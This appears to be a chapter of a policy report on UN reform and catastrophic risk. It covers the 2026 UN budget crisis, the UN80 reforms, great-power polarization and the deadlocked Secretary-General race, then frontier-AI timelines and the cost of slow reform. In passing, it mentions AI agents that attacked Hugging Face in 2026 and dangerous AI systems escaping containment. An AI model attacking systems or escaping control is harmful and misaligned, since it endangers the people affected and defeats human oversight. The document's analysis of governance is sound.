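Massoud (2026) reports in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* that a UN official told reporters non-payment is far more dangerous than late payment. When money is late, the UN slows its spending and catches up afterwards, but if a member state that owes 22 per cent of the regular budget never pays, the shortfall remains. Salaries take about 70 per cent of that budget, so unless the UN cut staff, losing 22 per cent would remove nearly three quarters of the money for everything else.

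An old financial rule made the gap worse. The UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget against members' future dues, even if it had never received that money. Suppose the UN budgets 100, one member fails to pay its 22, and the UN spends 78. The missing 22 counted as a saving, so the UN could bill its members only 78 the next year. If the same member again paid nothing, the UN would collect about 61.

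On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed that, for a four-year trial period, the UN would return unspent funds only when it has the cash. Without the change, the UN would have given up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, its controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He compared the decision to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

China had resisted treating the credit rule as the main problem. Its delegate told the budget committee that the root cause was the debt of the largest contributor, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026). He was right that American debt was the cause, but the rule was making the shortage worse, and other members could change it without American money. China has also added to the shortage by paying late in the year, since the UN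 cannot borrow while it waits.

Officials first expected the cash to run out in July, then in mid-August, then at the end of August. In January an official had said the UN might have to close its New York headquarters and cancel the September meeting of leaders. None of this happened, but the margin was narrow. China paid $641 million in September, which together with the American payment came to almost $1.4 billion, or about 40 per cent of the year's regular budget.

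### The price of paying

The United States formally has one of 193 votes on the UN budget, but it has used its money to gain more influence. In 1985 Congress threatened to cut American dues unless countries that paid more got more votes on the budget. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but in 1986 it agreed to seek the broadest possible agreement on budgets, and it has since adopted most of them by consensus. This gave large contributors something close to a veto without any amendment to the Charter.

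Congress again used unpaid dues to press for reform in the late 1990s, when the United States was in danger of losing its Assembly vote. Under a law known as the Helms-Biden agreement, the United States offered to pay old debts in return for reforms, which led to a cut in its share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. The conditions also barred the UN from taxing Americans, charging interest on arrears or borrowing from outside, which limited its ways of coping when the United States did not pay.

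The latest conditions emerged in April 2026. The Standard's *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* cites a report by the news agency Devex that Washington wanted nine quick reforms before releasing more money. These included changes to pensions, less business-class travel, fewer senior posts and a 10 per cent cut to long-running, ineffective peacekeeping missions. Washington also wanted to stop China from giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office.

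Guterres replied that assessed contributions are "non-negotiable" and separate from reform, according to The Straits Times' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’* (2026). He is right about the law, but he had no way to collect the debt. In October he proposed abolishing or downgrading 14 senior posts, which would partly meet one American demand. Britain also wanted fewer senior posts, so American pressure may not be the only reason for the proposal.

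This kind of pressure works best for demands that other governments can accept. It may also weaken the country that uses it. Some members of Congress worry that China will gain influence as the United States withholds money and leaves UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). For reformers concerned with catastrophic risks, the main danger is that Washington could fail to stop the General Assembly from creating a UN office on frontier AI and then refuse to fund it.

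### The UN80 Initiative

Guterres launched UN80 in March 2025, the organisation's 80th year. It has three parts: making the secretariat cheaper to run, reviewing nearly 4,000 mandates (the tasks that states have given the UN) and merging or reorganising UN bodies. The UN says UN80 is not meant to solve the financial crisis directly, though the crisis has shaped what states agreed to.

The most progress has been on savings. The Assembly adopted a 2026 budget $270 million, or about 7 per cent, below that of 2025, according to IISD. Guterres had proposed a 15 per cent cut, which some accounts mistakenly report as the cut adopted. Yeo (2026), of the Better World Campaign, which promotes American support for the UN, told Congress that the adopted cut was still the largest ever to the regular budget.

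The budget removed about 2,900 posts, and Guterres put the total at 3,116 by October, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). The UN has also combined its payroll operations, opened shared administrative centres in New York and Bangkok, and moved some jobs to cheaper cities. Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.41 billion, including building projects, which is about 1 per cent less than in 2026. The Assembly normally settles the budget in the last days of December.

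The review of mandates has so far produced mostly principles. RTP's *Aprovada resolução que dá continuidade às reformas das Nações Unidas* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted 168 to 4 to adopt rules for creating, carrying out and reviewing mandates, with Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea against. Governments find it much easier to agree that the UN has too many tasks than to name the ones it should drop, and a similar review in 2005 stalled over which mandates to end.

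On 3 September 2026, the Assembly approved the first merger, of the UN's staff college with its training and research institute. The combined body will start work under a new name in January 2027. Russia tried to postpone the decision, but the Assembly adopted it by 132 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to Kazinform. States had not yet decided on two larger mergers, of the UN Development Programme with the UN's project-services office, and of UN Women with the UN Population Fund. Joining two training bodies is sensible, but it is weak evidence of whether governments will merge bodies they care about.

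The United States treats UN80 as a chance to cut programmes and staff and return the UN to peace and security. China and some developing countries have jointly argued that it "is not simply about cutting budget or downsizing staff" and should put development first. Smaller states are divided. More than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that the cuts fell too heavily on human rights. Others said they fell too heavily on development or on junior staff, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Warns Unpaid Dues Near $1.6 Billion, As Budget Cuts Deepen* (2025). Switzerland, speaking also for Liechtenstein, warned that states would be back for "UN85, UN90, UN100" unless they fixed the cash shortage, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United States’ Payment Defaults* (2025).

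The budget crisis has at last made governments start merging UN bodies, but a cash shortage also leads to badly chosen cuts. Managers save money fastest by leaving vacancies open, delaying projects and encouraging staff to leave, whatever they work on.

### What the world pays to prevent catastrophe

Most of the bodies that deal directly with catastrophic risks have their own budgets, which partly protects them from the budget crisis at UN headquarters. The figures below are approximate.

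| Body | Budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Just over €400 million a year, more than a third of it for verification | Compulsory dues, plus gifts |
| Chemical weapons organisation | About €70 million a year in 2019 | Mostly compulsory dues |
| Biological Weapons Convention meetings and support unit | About $2 million a year | The convention's members |
| WHO | $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, for all its work | Mostly gifts |
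| UN scientific panel on AI | No compulsory budget of its own | Existing UN resources, plus gifts |

Lack of money explains only some of the gaps in this table. Multiplying the Biological Weapons Convention's budget by ten would cost about $18 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of the UN's regular budget, but states would still have to agree to inspections. Lack of money is a more direct problem for the AI panel, which relies on a shrinking secretariat and a few donors.

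Separate budgets do not protect these bodies when a large contributor leaves or stops paying. After the United States announced its withdrawal from WHO, the remaining members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than staff had first planned. Within the UN, Guterres's proposal for 2026 cut funding for the missions that mediate and monitor conflicts by more than 21 per cent. This could matter more for nuclear risk than losing another report, though nobody can measure the effect. Other functions, such as feeding people after a nuclear war, already had no funding.

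### Other ways to pay

The simplest remedy is to lower the maximum share of the budget that any country pays. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested this in 1985, and the ceiling usually linked with the idea is 10 per cent. At today's rates, that would cut the combined share of the United States and China by 22 percentage points of the regular budget, or about $760 million a year. The other members would have to pay 38 per cent more. If either great power then refused to pay, the UN would lose 10 per cent of its budget, which it could survive. However, the United States would have gained a large discount after refusing to pay, which might encourage other states to withhold their dues. The equal-rate dues proposed by Lopez-Claros and colleagues would instead increase the UN's dependence on the largest economies. States have to agree on a new scale by the end of 2027.

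Levies on global activities could raise far more. Currency traders exchanged about $9.6 trillion a day in 2025. A levy of $2 per million dollars traded would raise nearly $5 billion a year if trading did not fall, more than the UN's regular budget. But national governments would have to collect the money, and much of the trading takes place in London and New York, so Britain and the United States could withhold the levy as easily as they can withhold their dues.

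Smaller levies have worked when a few willing countries started them. Since 2006, France and several other countries have charged air passengers a small tax that helps pay for medicines in poorer countries. A compulsory levy on shipping emissions has been much harder to agree on. In October 2025, governments at the UN's shipping agency postponed a decision on such a levy for a year after the United States threatened countries that supported it. Any levy large enough to free the UN from dependence on its main funders will probably meet the same opposition.

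An endowment would pay for work out of its investment income. If it could safely spend 4 per cent of its value a year, $50 million would cover the Biological Weapons Convention's entire annual budget, but replacing US dues to the UN's regular budget would take about $19 billion. Endowments are therefore realistic only for small technical bodies. Even then, governments might reduce their own payments because of the fund, leaving the body no richer. Donors could guard against this by releasing money only while members kept paying their dues.

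A private gift has already helped to reduce nuclear risk. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million backed by the investor Warren Buffett for an international reserve of reactor fuel, so that countries would have less reason to enrich their own uranium. The offer required governments to add $100 million, which they did. The International Atomic Energy Agency is in charge of the reserve, which received its fuel in 2019.

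Relying on donations would be riskier for AI oversight, because the richest likely donors include the companies that need overseeing. A company could threaten to stop donating before an unwelcome report came out. Even without a threat, staff might soften the report because they knew the company helped pay their salaries. A compulsory fee on developers, set by governments and paid into a common fund, would prevent companies from withholding money to influence oversight. Nuclear regulators in some countries already charge the plants they inspect. An international fee would need a treaty, and the United States would have to collect much of the money.

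## How polarization and fragmentation block reform

UN reforms fail for several political reasons that are easy to confuse. States may belong to camps that reject each other's proposals. Parties within a state may disagree so sharply that its promises last only until the next election. Responsibility for a problem may be split among so many institutions that none of them has to solve it. These obstacles often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a later American president could still abandon a compromise between the United States and China.

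### Measuring the division between states

Divisions between states hinder reform most where the rules require broad agreement, as they do for Charter amendments and conferences that work by consensus. If each camp judges a proposal by who made it, even one that would help everybody can fail.

Political scientists usually measure such divisions from votes in the General Assembly. The simplest method is to count how often two countries vote alike, but this rate can change with the agenda even when neither country changes its position. For example, two governments might agree on eight resolutions out of ten one year. If the Assembly votes on the same ten the next year and adds ten more on a subject they have always disagreed about, their rate of agreement falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

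Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, found a way around this problem. They give each state a position on a line for each year and explain its votes with a simple model:

z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the state's position, β is how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and ε is everything else that affects the vote. Two cut-off points on z separate a vote in favour, an abstention and a vote against. The Assembly votes on many texts that hardly change from year to year, and the model keeps β and the cut-off points fixed for these. If a state starts to vote differently on the same text, researchers can then attribute the change to the state and not to the agenda.

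Estimates based on votes in the UN General Assembly place governments along a line that mostly reflects how far they support the international order led by the United States. They show Moscow moving sharply towards the Western states around 1990 and later moving away again. The estimates are less useful for predicting what states will do about AI or pathogens, because the Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote, and many of those it does vote on concern the Middle East, nuclear weapons or human rights.

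In some recent General Assembly votes, states have not divided into two fixed camps. In March 2022 the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5. In February 2025 it adopted another text on the war by only 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. Because the texts differed, the totals alone cannot show how far opinion had moved. A year later, Russia, China and America's European allies all voted to appoint the AI panel, while the United States voted against. On AI, the division has looked more like one great power opposing most of the states that voted than like a split between two blocs. Reformers can outvote the United States in the Assembly, but not in the Security Council, where it has a veto.

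### The deadlock over the next Secretary-General

The choice of a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, shows how much a few permanent members can delay. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, which requires at least nine votes and no veto. Council members first test support in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". On 16 October the permanent members began using ballots of a different colour, which showed how many potential vetoes each candidate faced but not who had cast them. Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026) reported that at least one permanent member opposed every candidate then in the race.

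Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, has led nearly every poll. Her support fell to seven votes in August, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), and rose to twelve on 5 November. The table shows the leaked results of the tenth poll, on 30 November, for the four leading candidates.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
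|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The results are unofficial, and news reports disagree about Rodrigues-Birkett. Grynspan has two more votes than she needs, so the Council could recommend her at once if the two permanent members against her abstained. Nusseibeh, who joined the race only in October, has eight votes, one short of what she needs. JNS's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* says she would win if the one permanent member against her changed its mind, but that member would have to vote for her, not just abstain.

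Nobody outside the Security Council can be sure which members are blocking which candidates. In October, American media reported that Washington opposed all seven candidates for Secretary-General, and its ambassador, Mike Waltz, would not comment. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* cites a diplomat who thought Britain had probably voted against Nusseibeh. Human rights groups have criticised her over accusations that her country supports a militia in Sudan's civil war, which it denies. According to Arab News, a group of Republican lawmakers has urged the Trump administration to veto Grynspan because of her alleged views on abortion, which would let a dispute between American parties determine the outcome.

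By early December the Council had made no recommendation. It has decided later than that before, settling on Kurt Waldheim only on 21 December 1971, ten days before he took office. But it has already held ten polls, equaling the record set in 1996, and the UN has no procedure for starting a year without a Secretary-General. Waltz has mentioned "caretaker or interim options". Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who had been fairly confident of a deal before Christmas, now finds a vacancy more credible each day.

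The Assembly has found ways around such a deadlock before. In 1950, when the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, the Assembly extended his term by three years without the Council's recommendation. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. After Dag Hammarskjöld died in 1961, the two superpowers compromised on U Thant as acting Secretary-General, and he later received a full appointment. This worked much better than extending Lie's term because both superpowers accepted Thant.

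A caretaker secretary-general in 2027 could keep the UN's staff paid, but a temporary mandate would make it much harder to merge UN bodies, appoint an envoy for future generations or get governments to meet Guterres's deadline for a global framework on AI risks. The deadlock could therefore delay reforms that no state has vetoed.

### Why states leave

A government that dislikes an international organisation can also leave it. In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied membership of 493 organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when others had already left. A state's power within the organisation also mattered, but nationalism was not the main explanation.

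The finding about others leaving first is harder to interpret than the rest, because states that leave one after another may be copying each other or may share a grievance. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and Argentina did the same about two weeks later. But Argentina's president was already an ally of Donald Trump and had similar complaints about the handling of COVID-19.

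The recent American withdrawals are unusually numerous. In 2025 the United States began leaving the WHO, the Paris Agreement and UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency), and stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN, including the 1992 climate convention. That order alone called for a third as many withdrawals as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted for all countries over about seven decades.

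The comparison is a little unfair, because their study counted formal departures by member states. The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026) reports that the United States has pulled out of dozens of UN agencies, but many of these are offices, funds or commissions with no separate membership to give up. Leaving them mainly means no longer sending money and people.

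Reform can be easier to agree on when a country leaves the negotiations. The Pandemic Agreement passed with no opposing votes after the United States left the talks. But it will not bind the United States, where many of the companies that would develop vaccines are based. A weaker agreement that included the United States might have protected more people, though nobody knows whether the US government would have accepted one.

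In later work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments often withdraw, or threaten to, in order to bargain for changes. This suggests that other members can sometimes bring a state back by meeting its demands. UNESCO is a discouraging example. The United States left in 1984, complaining about its politics and management, returned in 2003 after reforms, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. Since 2017, US policy on membership has changed with each new president, and reforms at UNESCO are unlikely to have prevented that.

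### Promises that last until the next election

Since 2017, American membership in international bodies and agreements has mostly followed the party in the White House. Donald Trump left the Paris Agreement and began to leave the WHO, Joe Biden reversed both decisions, and Trump then reversed Biden's. Party does not fully explain these reversals, since one Republican president took the United States out of UNESCO in 1984 and another took it back in.

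The prospect of such reversals weakens agreements even before anyone breaks them. Suppose a country must spend 10 units upfront to make its laboratories safe, and gains 3 units for every year that the United States follows the same rules. If the agreement lasts twelve years, the country gains 36 units, far more than it spent. If a new US president withdraws from the agreement after three years, the country gains only 9 and would have done better not to sign. It may therefore refuse to sign even if it believes the current president is sincere.

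The US Constitution offers a partial remedy by requiring two thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, which in most years takes support from more than one party. The same rule lets 34 of the 100 senators block a treaty. The margin has varied from vote to vote.

| Treaty | Year of Senate vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | 83 | 15 | Approved |
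| Montreal Protocol | 1988 | 83 | 0 | Approved |
| Ban on chemical weapons | 1997 | 74 | 26 | Approved |
| Ban on nuclear tests | 1999 | 48 | 51 | Rejected |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear arms | 2010 | 71 | 26 | Approved |
| Rights of people with disabilities | 2012 | 61 | 38 | Rejected |
| Kigali Amendment, on warming gases | 2022 | 69 | 27 | Approved |

Seven selected votes cannot establish a trend, partly because the treaties imposed such different obligations. The vote on the disability treaty is still worrying. Most Republican senators voted against the treaty even though it drew on American law and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. But such opposition is not inevitable. Twenty-one Republicans voted for the Kigali Amendment, which American manufacturers wanted because they expected to sell the substitutes.

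Presidents can avoid the Senate by joining an agreement on their own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but a successor can then leave just as easily. If Congress writes the agreement's duties into domestic law, a president needs longer to undo them.

There is less research on how other countries react. The political scientist Rachel Myrick surveyed the British public for *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022) and found that people prompted to think about American polarization took a worse view of Britain's relationship with the United States. Her experiment does not show how diplomats behave in a negotiation. It is also hard to separate distrust of American divisions from dislike of a particular president.

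American politicians now disagree sharply on AI. Trump rejects global rules, while the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes. The new Congress can hold hearings and argue over funding, but it cannot join a treaty without the president. Other governments may reasonably expect the American position to change in 2029 and perhaps change back four years later.

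One-party states do not risk a new ruling party abandoning their commitments, but their promises are not necessarily more reliable. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years without a change of ruling party.

### Washington and Beijing on the UN's role in AI

The United States and China disagree about how much the UN should do on AI. Both are also building groups of their own, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing and meeting summary for the Brookings Institution (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the United States took part only at working level. A White House adviser spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Two weeks earlier, Washington had hosted a summit for Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and rare earths.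 The group now has 24 signatories, including the European Union.

China speaks more favourably of the UN, and has also continued with its plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. China presents the body as a way to help countries build their own AI, rather than as an exclusive club. This appeals to governments at the UN. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, they were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

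Experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that either group had much to offer yet. They noted that the Chinese organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and that Pax Silica had no public roadmap. Some feared that the two together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between blocs. The participants were unnamed, and Brookings receives general funding from several large AI companies. For catastrophic risk, it matters more that neither group is mainly about limiting dangerous systems, a fact that is easy to check.

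Outside both groups, the US and China made an agreement on AI incidents in September that included a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China four days before Bessent spoke.

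The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also committed themselves to reforming the UN. Their declaration of 19 November, as reported in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), calls for the organisation to respond more effectively to global challenges but does not specify how. In the ninth straw poll the next day, every candidate for Secretary-General faced opposition from at least two permanent members of the Security Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026).

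Talks between the two powers are worth having, because the UN's scientific panel estimates that they hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But other countries cannot see what the two powers promise each other, and cannot complain if one side ignores it. The UN could help by turning a private understanding into a written rule open to everyone, if both governments wanted that.

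### When overlapping institutions help

Seven international gatherings dealt with AI between 15 June and 25 July 2026, in France, Washington, Geneva and China. Participation in such efforts is very uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states belonged to all seven leading AI initiatives, while a hundred others belonged to none.

Overlap between international bodies can block reform without anyone openly opposing it. A government that dislikes a proposal can say that another body is already handling the subject. Russia has used this argument against moving talks on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where it could not block them. Officials may also defend their own organisation's role, and donors may divide their money among so many bodies that none can hire enough engineers.

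Chesterman's essay reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) by Matthijs Maas, who is more hopeful about this crowded field. Maas studies how AI changes society, how it disrupts law and government, and how the institutions that deal with it affect one another. He wants reformers to judge the whole set of institutions by whether it works, can survive change and has consistent parts, and he does not recommend one world body or any other single blueprint. Several institutions can try different rules and learn from the results, and they suit a world whose governments want different things.

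Chesterman finds this too optimistic. He argues that institutional design is inseparable from the question of who has power, and that a few companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. Companies may also look for countries with looser rules. He discloses that he was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, so he knows these institutions well but is not a detached observer.

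Whether overlap between institutions helps depends a good deal on the task. Suppose six bodies work independently to invent a reliable test for dangerous AI, and each has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 82 per cent, and everyone can then use the test. Now suppose six countries, also working independently, each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous system from escaping. The chance that all six succeed is only about 74 per cent, and one failure could harm everybody. Separate experiments are therefore valuable for inventing a test, but containing dangerous systems requires a common minimum standard.

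States can also choose the forum most likely to give them what they want, a practice called forum shopping. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved talks on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency to the world trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines left a consensus-based conference and wrote a stronger treaty elsewhere. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp conclude that forum shopping may help or hurt AI governance.

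Fragmentation is most dangerous when a government can satisfy its critics by joining only the weakest forum. States could reduce this danger by agreeing that joining one body never excuses a member from the rules of another. They also need a common definition of an AI incident to compare results. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions while keeping separate laws. One participant at the Brookings meeting hoped the UN could act like the conductor of an orchestra, but the General Assembly cannot give orders to most of those it would need to coordinate.

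### What rivals agreed on during the Cold War

The Cold War is good evidence that rivals can reduce a global danger without first becoming friends. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the Americans had made agreement easier by dropping a plan to share a nuclear fleet with their European allies. The two governments signed the treaty in July 1968. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia the next month delayed the US Senate's approval but did not prevent it.

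The campaign against smallpox involved more generous cooperation. A Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed worldwide eradication to the WHO's members in 1958. Progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began a larger programme under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Soviet military scientists were meanwhile preparing smallpox as a weapon, so the United States and the Soviet Union were able to cooperate despite having good reason to distrust each other.

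Some of the conditions behind these successes exist today, but more of them exist for pathogens than for AI.

| Condition | Non-proliferation | Smallpox | Engineered pathogens now | Frontier AI now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals fear the same outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, if terrorists are the danger | Partly |
| Rules fall mainly on other countries or groups | Yes | No, but the costs were low | Yes, for rules about terrorists | No |
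| Others can see whether the effort works | Partly, through inspections | Yes, by counting cases | Hardly | Hardly |
| Neither rival loses an advantage | Largely | Yes | Largely, without inspections | No |

A rule to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States and China would mostly be restricting others. Limits on their own frontier systems would be more like the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles, reached in 1972 after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. China is still far behind the United States, which has about five times as much of the computing power counted by the UN panel.

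Smallpox eradication also relied on an organisation that both rivals belonged to. The United States has left the WHO, but this need not be permanent. The Soviet Union stopped taking part in 1949 and returned in the mid-1950s, only a few years before Zhdanov made his proposal. If the remaining members keep the WHO's laboratories and outbreak network working, a later American government will have more reason to rejoin.

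## Whether reform over decades is too slow for AI

The Soviet Union was slow to return to the WHO but still came back in time for the campaign against smallpox. Reformers may not have as long with AI. Some AI developers expect AI to take over much of their own research before 2030, when campaigners hope a conference on the Charter will begin. Other experts think general AI is decades away, which would leave time for some of the slower reforms.

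### Forecasts and lead times

Some of the shortest forecasts come from AI companies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), an article in The Decoder, reported that Jack Clark saw about a 30 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. People at these companies know the technology well, but investors may reward them for sounding close to a breakthrough. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

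The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects a slower path. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, although medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. Forecasters with strong track records gave 2047 on the same assumption. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

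These forecasts are partly about different things. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could be very dangerous long before it meets that standard, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fell far short of it. The 2050 date therefore does not mean the world is safe until then. But an automated researcher would not be a catastrophe in itself, and a shortage of chips might limit what it could do.

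The table shows when a reform would be ready if the process began in January 2027 and states moved as fast as they did in an earlier case.

| Earlier case | Time it took | Ready at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI, from promise to first report | 22 months | Late 2028 |
| Ozone treaties, from convention to trade bans | 5 years | 2032 |
| Pandemic Agreement, from emergency to taking effect, if members finish on time | 9 years | 2036 |
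| Nuclear material, from statute to inspection of everything declared | 16 years | 2043 |
| Nuclear material, from statute to wider searches | 41 years | 2068 |

The ozone and nuclear dates are generous, because those clocks start with a first agreement and no agreement to limit frontier AI exists.

If Clark is right, governments can count only on steps that need no ratification. They could agree on a definition of an AI incident, require developers to report incidents, and share the reports through the UN's directory of cyber contacts. The Security Council could adopt a narrow resolution on AI and biological weapons. The talks on common understandings in New York in May 2027, less than a year before OpenAI's target date, would be a natural place to agree on the definition.

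If general AI arrives in the early 2030s, a framework convention with trade restrictions might be ready just in time. States would have to start almost at once and negotiate as fast as they did on ozone, even though AI has no substitutes like those that made CFCs easier to give up.

A date near 2050 would leave time to build an inspection agency at the pace nuclear inspections developed, and several years to correct its mistakes. It would also leave time to amend the UN Charter, although lack of time has never been the main obstacle to limiting the veto.

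### What waiting costs

The simplest way to put a price on delay is to assume that the chance of catastrophe, p, is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The world gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p, and through T years with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If the annual probability of a catastrophe, p, is 0.2 per cent, the cumulative probability, P, is about 1 per cent over 5 years and 3.9 per cent over 20. If reform would eliminate the danger and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, taking 20 years instead of 5 would lead to about 23 million more deaths on average, slightly more than Stauffer and colleagues' upper estimate for COVID-19.

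Whether reform over decades is too slow depends heavily on p, the annual risk, which nobody has measured. Many arguments about whether the UN is too slow are disagreements about this number. Over 20 years, the total risk is 0.4 per cent if p is 0.02 per cent, and 33 per cent if p is 2 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out two important possibilities. The danger may rise as AI systems become more capable, and a reform may reduce it long before the reform is complete. The next table compares a weak reform that removes a quarter of the danger after 2 years with a strong one that removes nine tenths after 15 years. In the last column, the yearly danger starts at 0.2 per cent and doubles every 5 years.

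| Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | Constant danger | Rising danger |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| Weak reform after 2 years | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| Strong reform after 15 years | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Weak reform first, then the strong one | 2.4% | 6.0% |

If the danger is constant, the weak reform does as much good over 20 years as the strong one. If the danger rises, the strong reform does more good even though it comes 13 years later, because it arrives before the worst years. Critics of gradual reform tend to miss this argument for patient institution-building. But if the strong reform had only an even chance of happening, the overall risk in the last column would be about 10.8 per cent, the same as for the weak reform.

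The comparison also depends on when the danger comes, since a 15-year reform would do nothing about a disaster in 2029. The danger might also fall, for instance if companies found reliable ways to control AI agents. Hurried rules carry risks because governments could ban the wrong thing or give a few officials powers that nobody can later take back. These factors can't be reduced to one number, but in all these examples the best result comes from starting with a weak measure and continuing to work on a strong one.

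### Whether major change needs a crisis

Chesterman argues that major change in the institutions of world order "requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the UN. He traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons to the gas attacks of the First World War. If he is right, gradual reform will achieve little until a disaster happens.

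States have made some important changes without a crisis. They enlarged the Security Council in 1965 because decolonisation had changed the UN's membership. In 2016 they agreed to cut HFCs, gases that warm the climate, without a disaster forcing them to. Chesterman himself names the Montreal Protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. The discovery of the ozone hole could be called a crisis, but if every alarming discovery counts as one, almost no case could disprove the claim that important changes need a crisis.

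His own examples also show that a crisis does not determine when states act or what they agree to. The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology failed within about a year of Hiroshima, and states did not approve the IAEA's statute until 1956. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and states banned its use in 1925, but a treaty with inspectors did not open for signature until 1993. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to an agreement without inspectors.

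The claim is most plausible for institutions with power over the strongest states, such as the Security Council. Governments seem willing to create these only after a war has discredited the old arrangements. It is less plausible for treaties, agencies and reporting duties, which states have created in calmer times.

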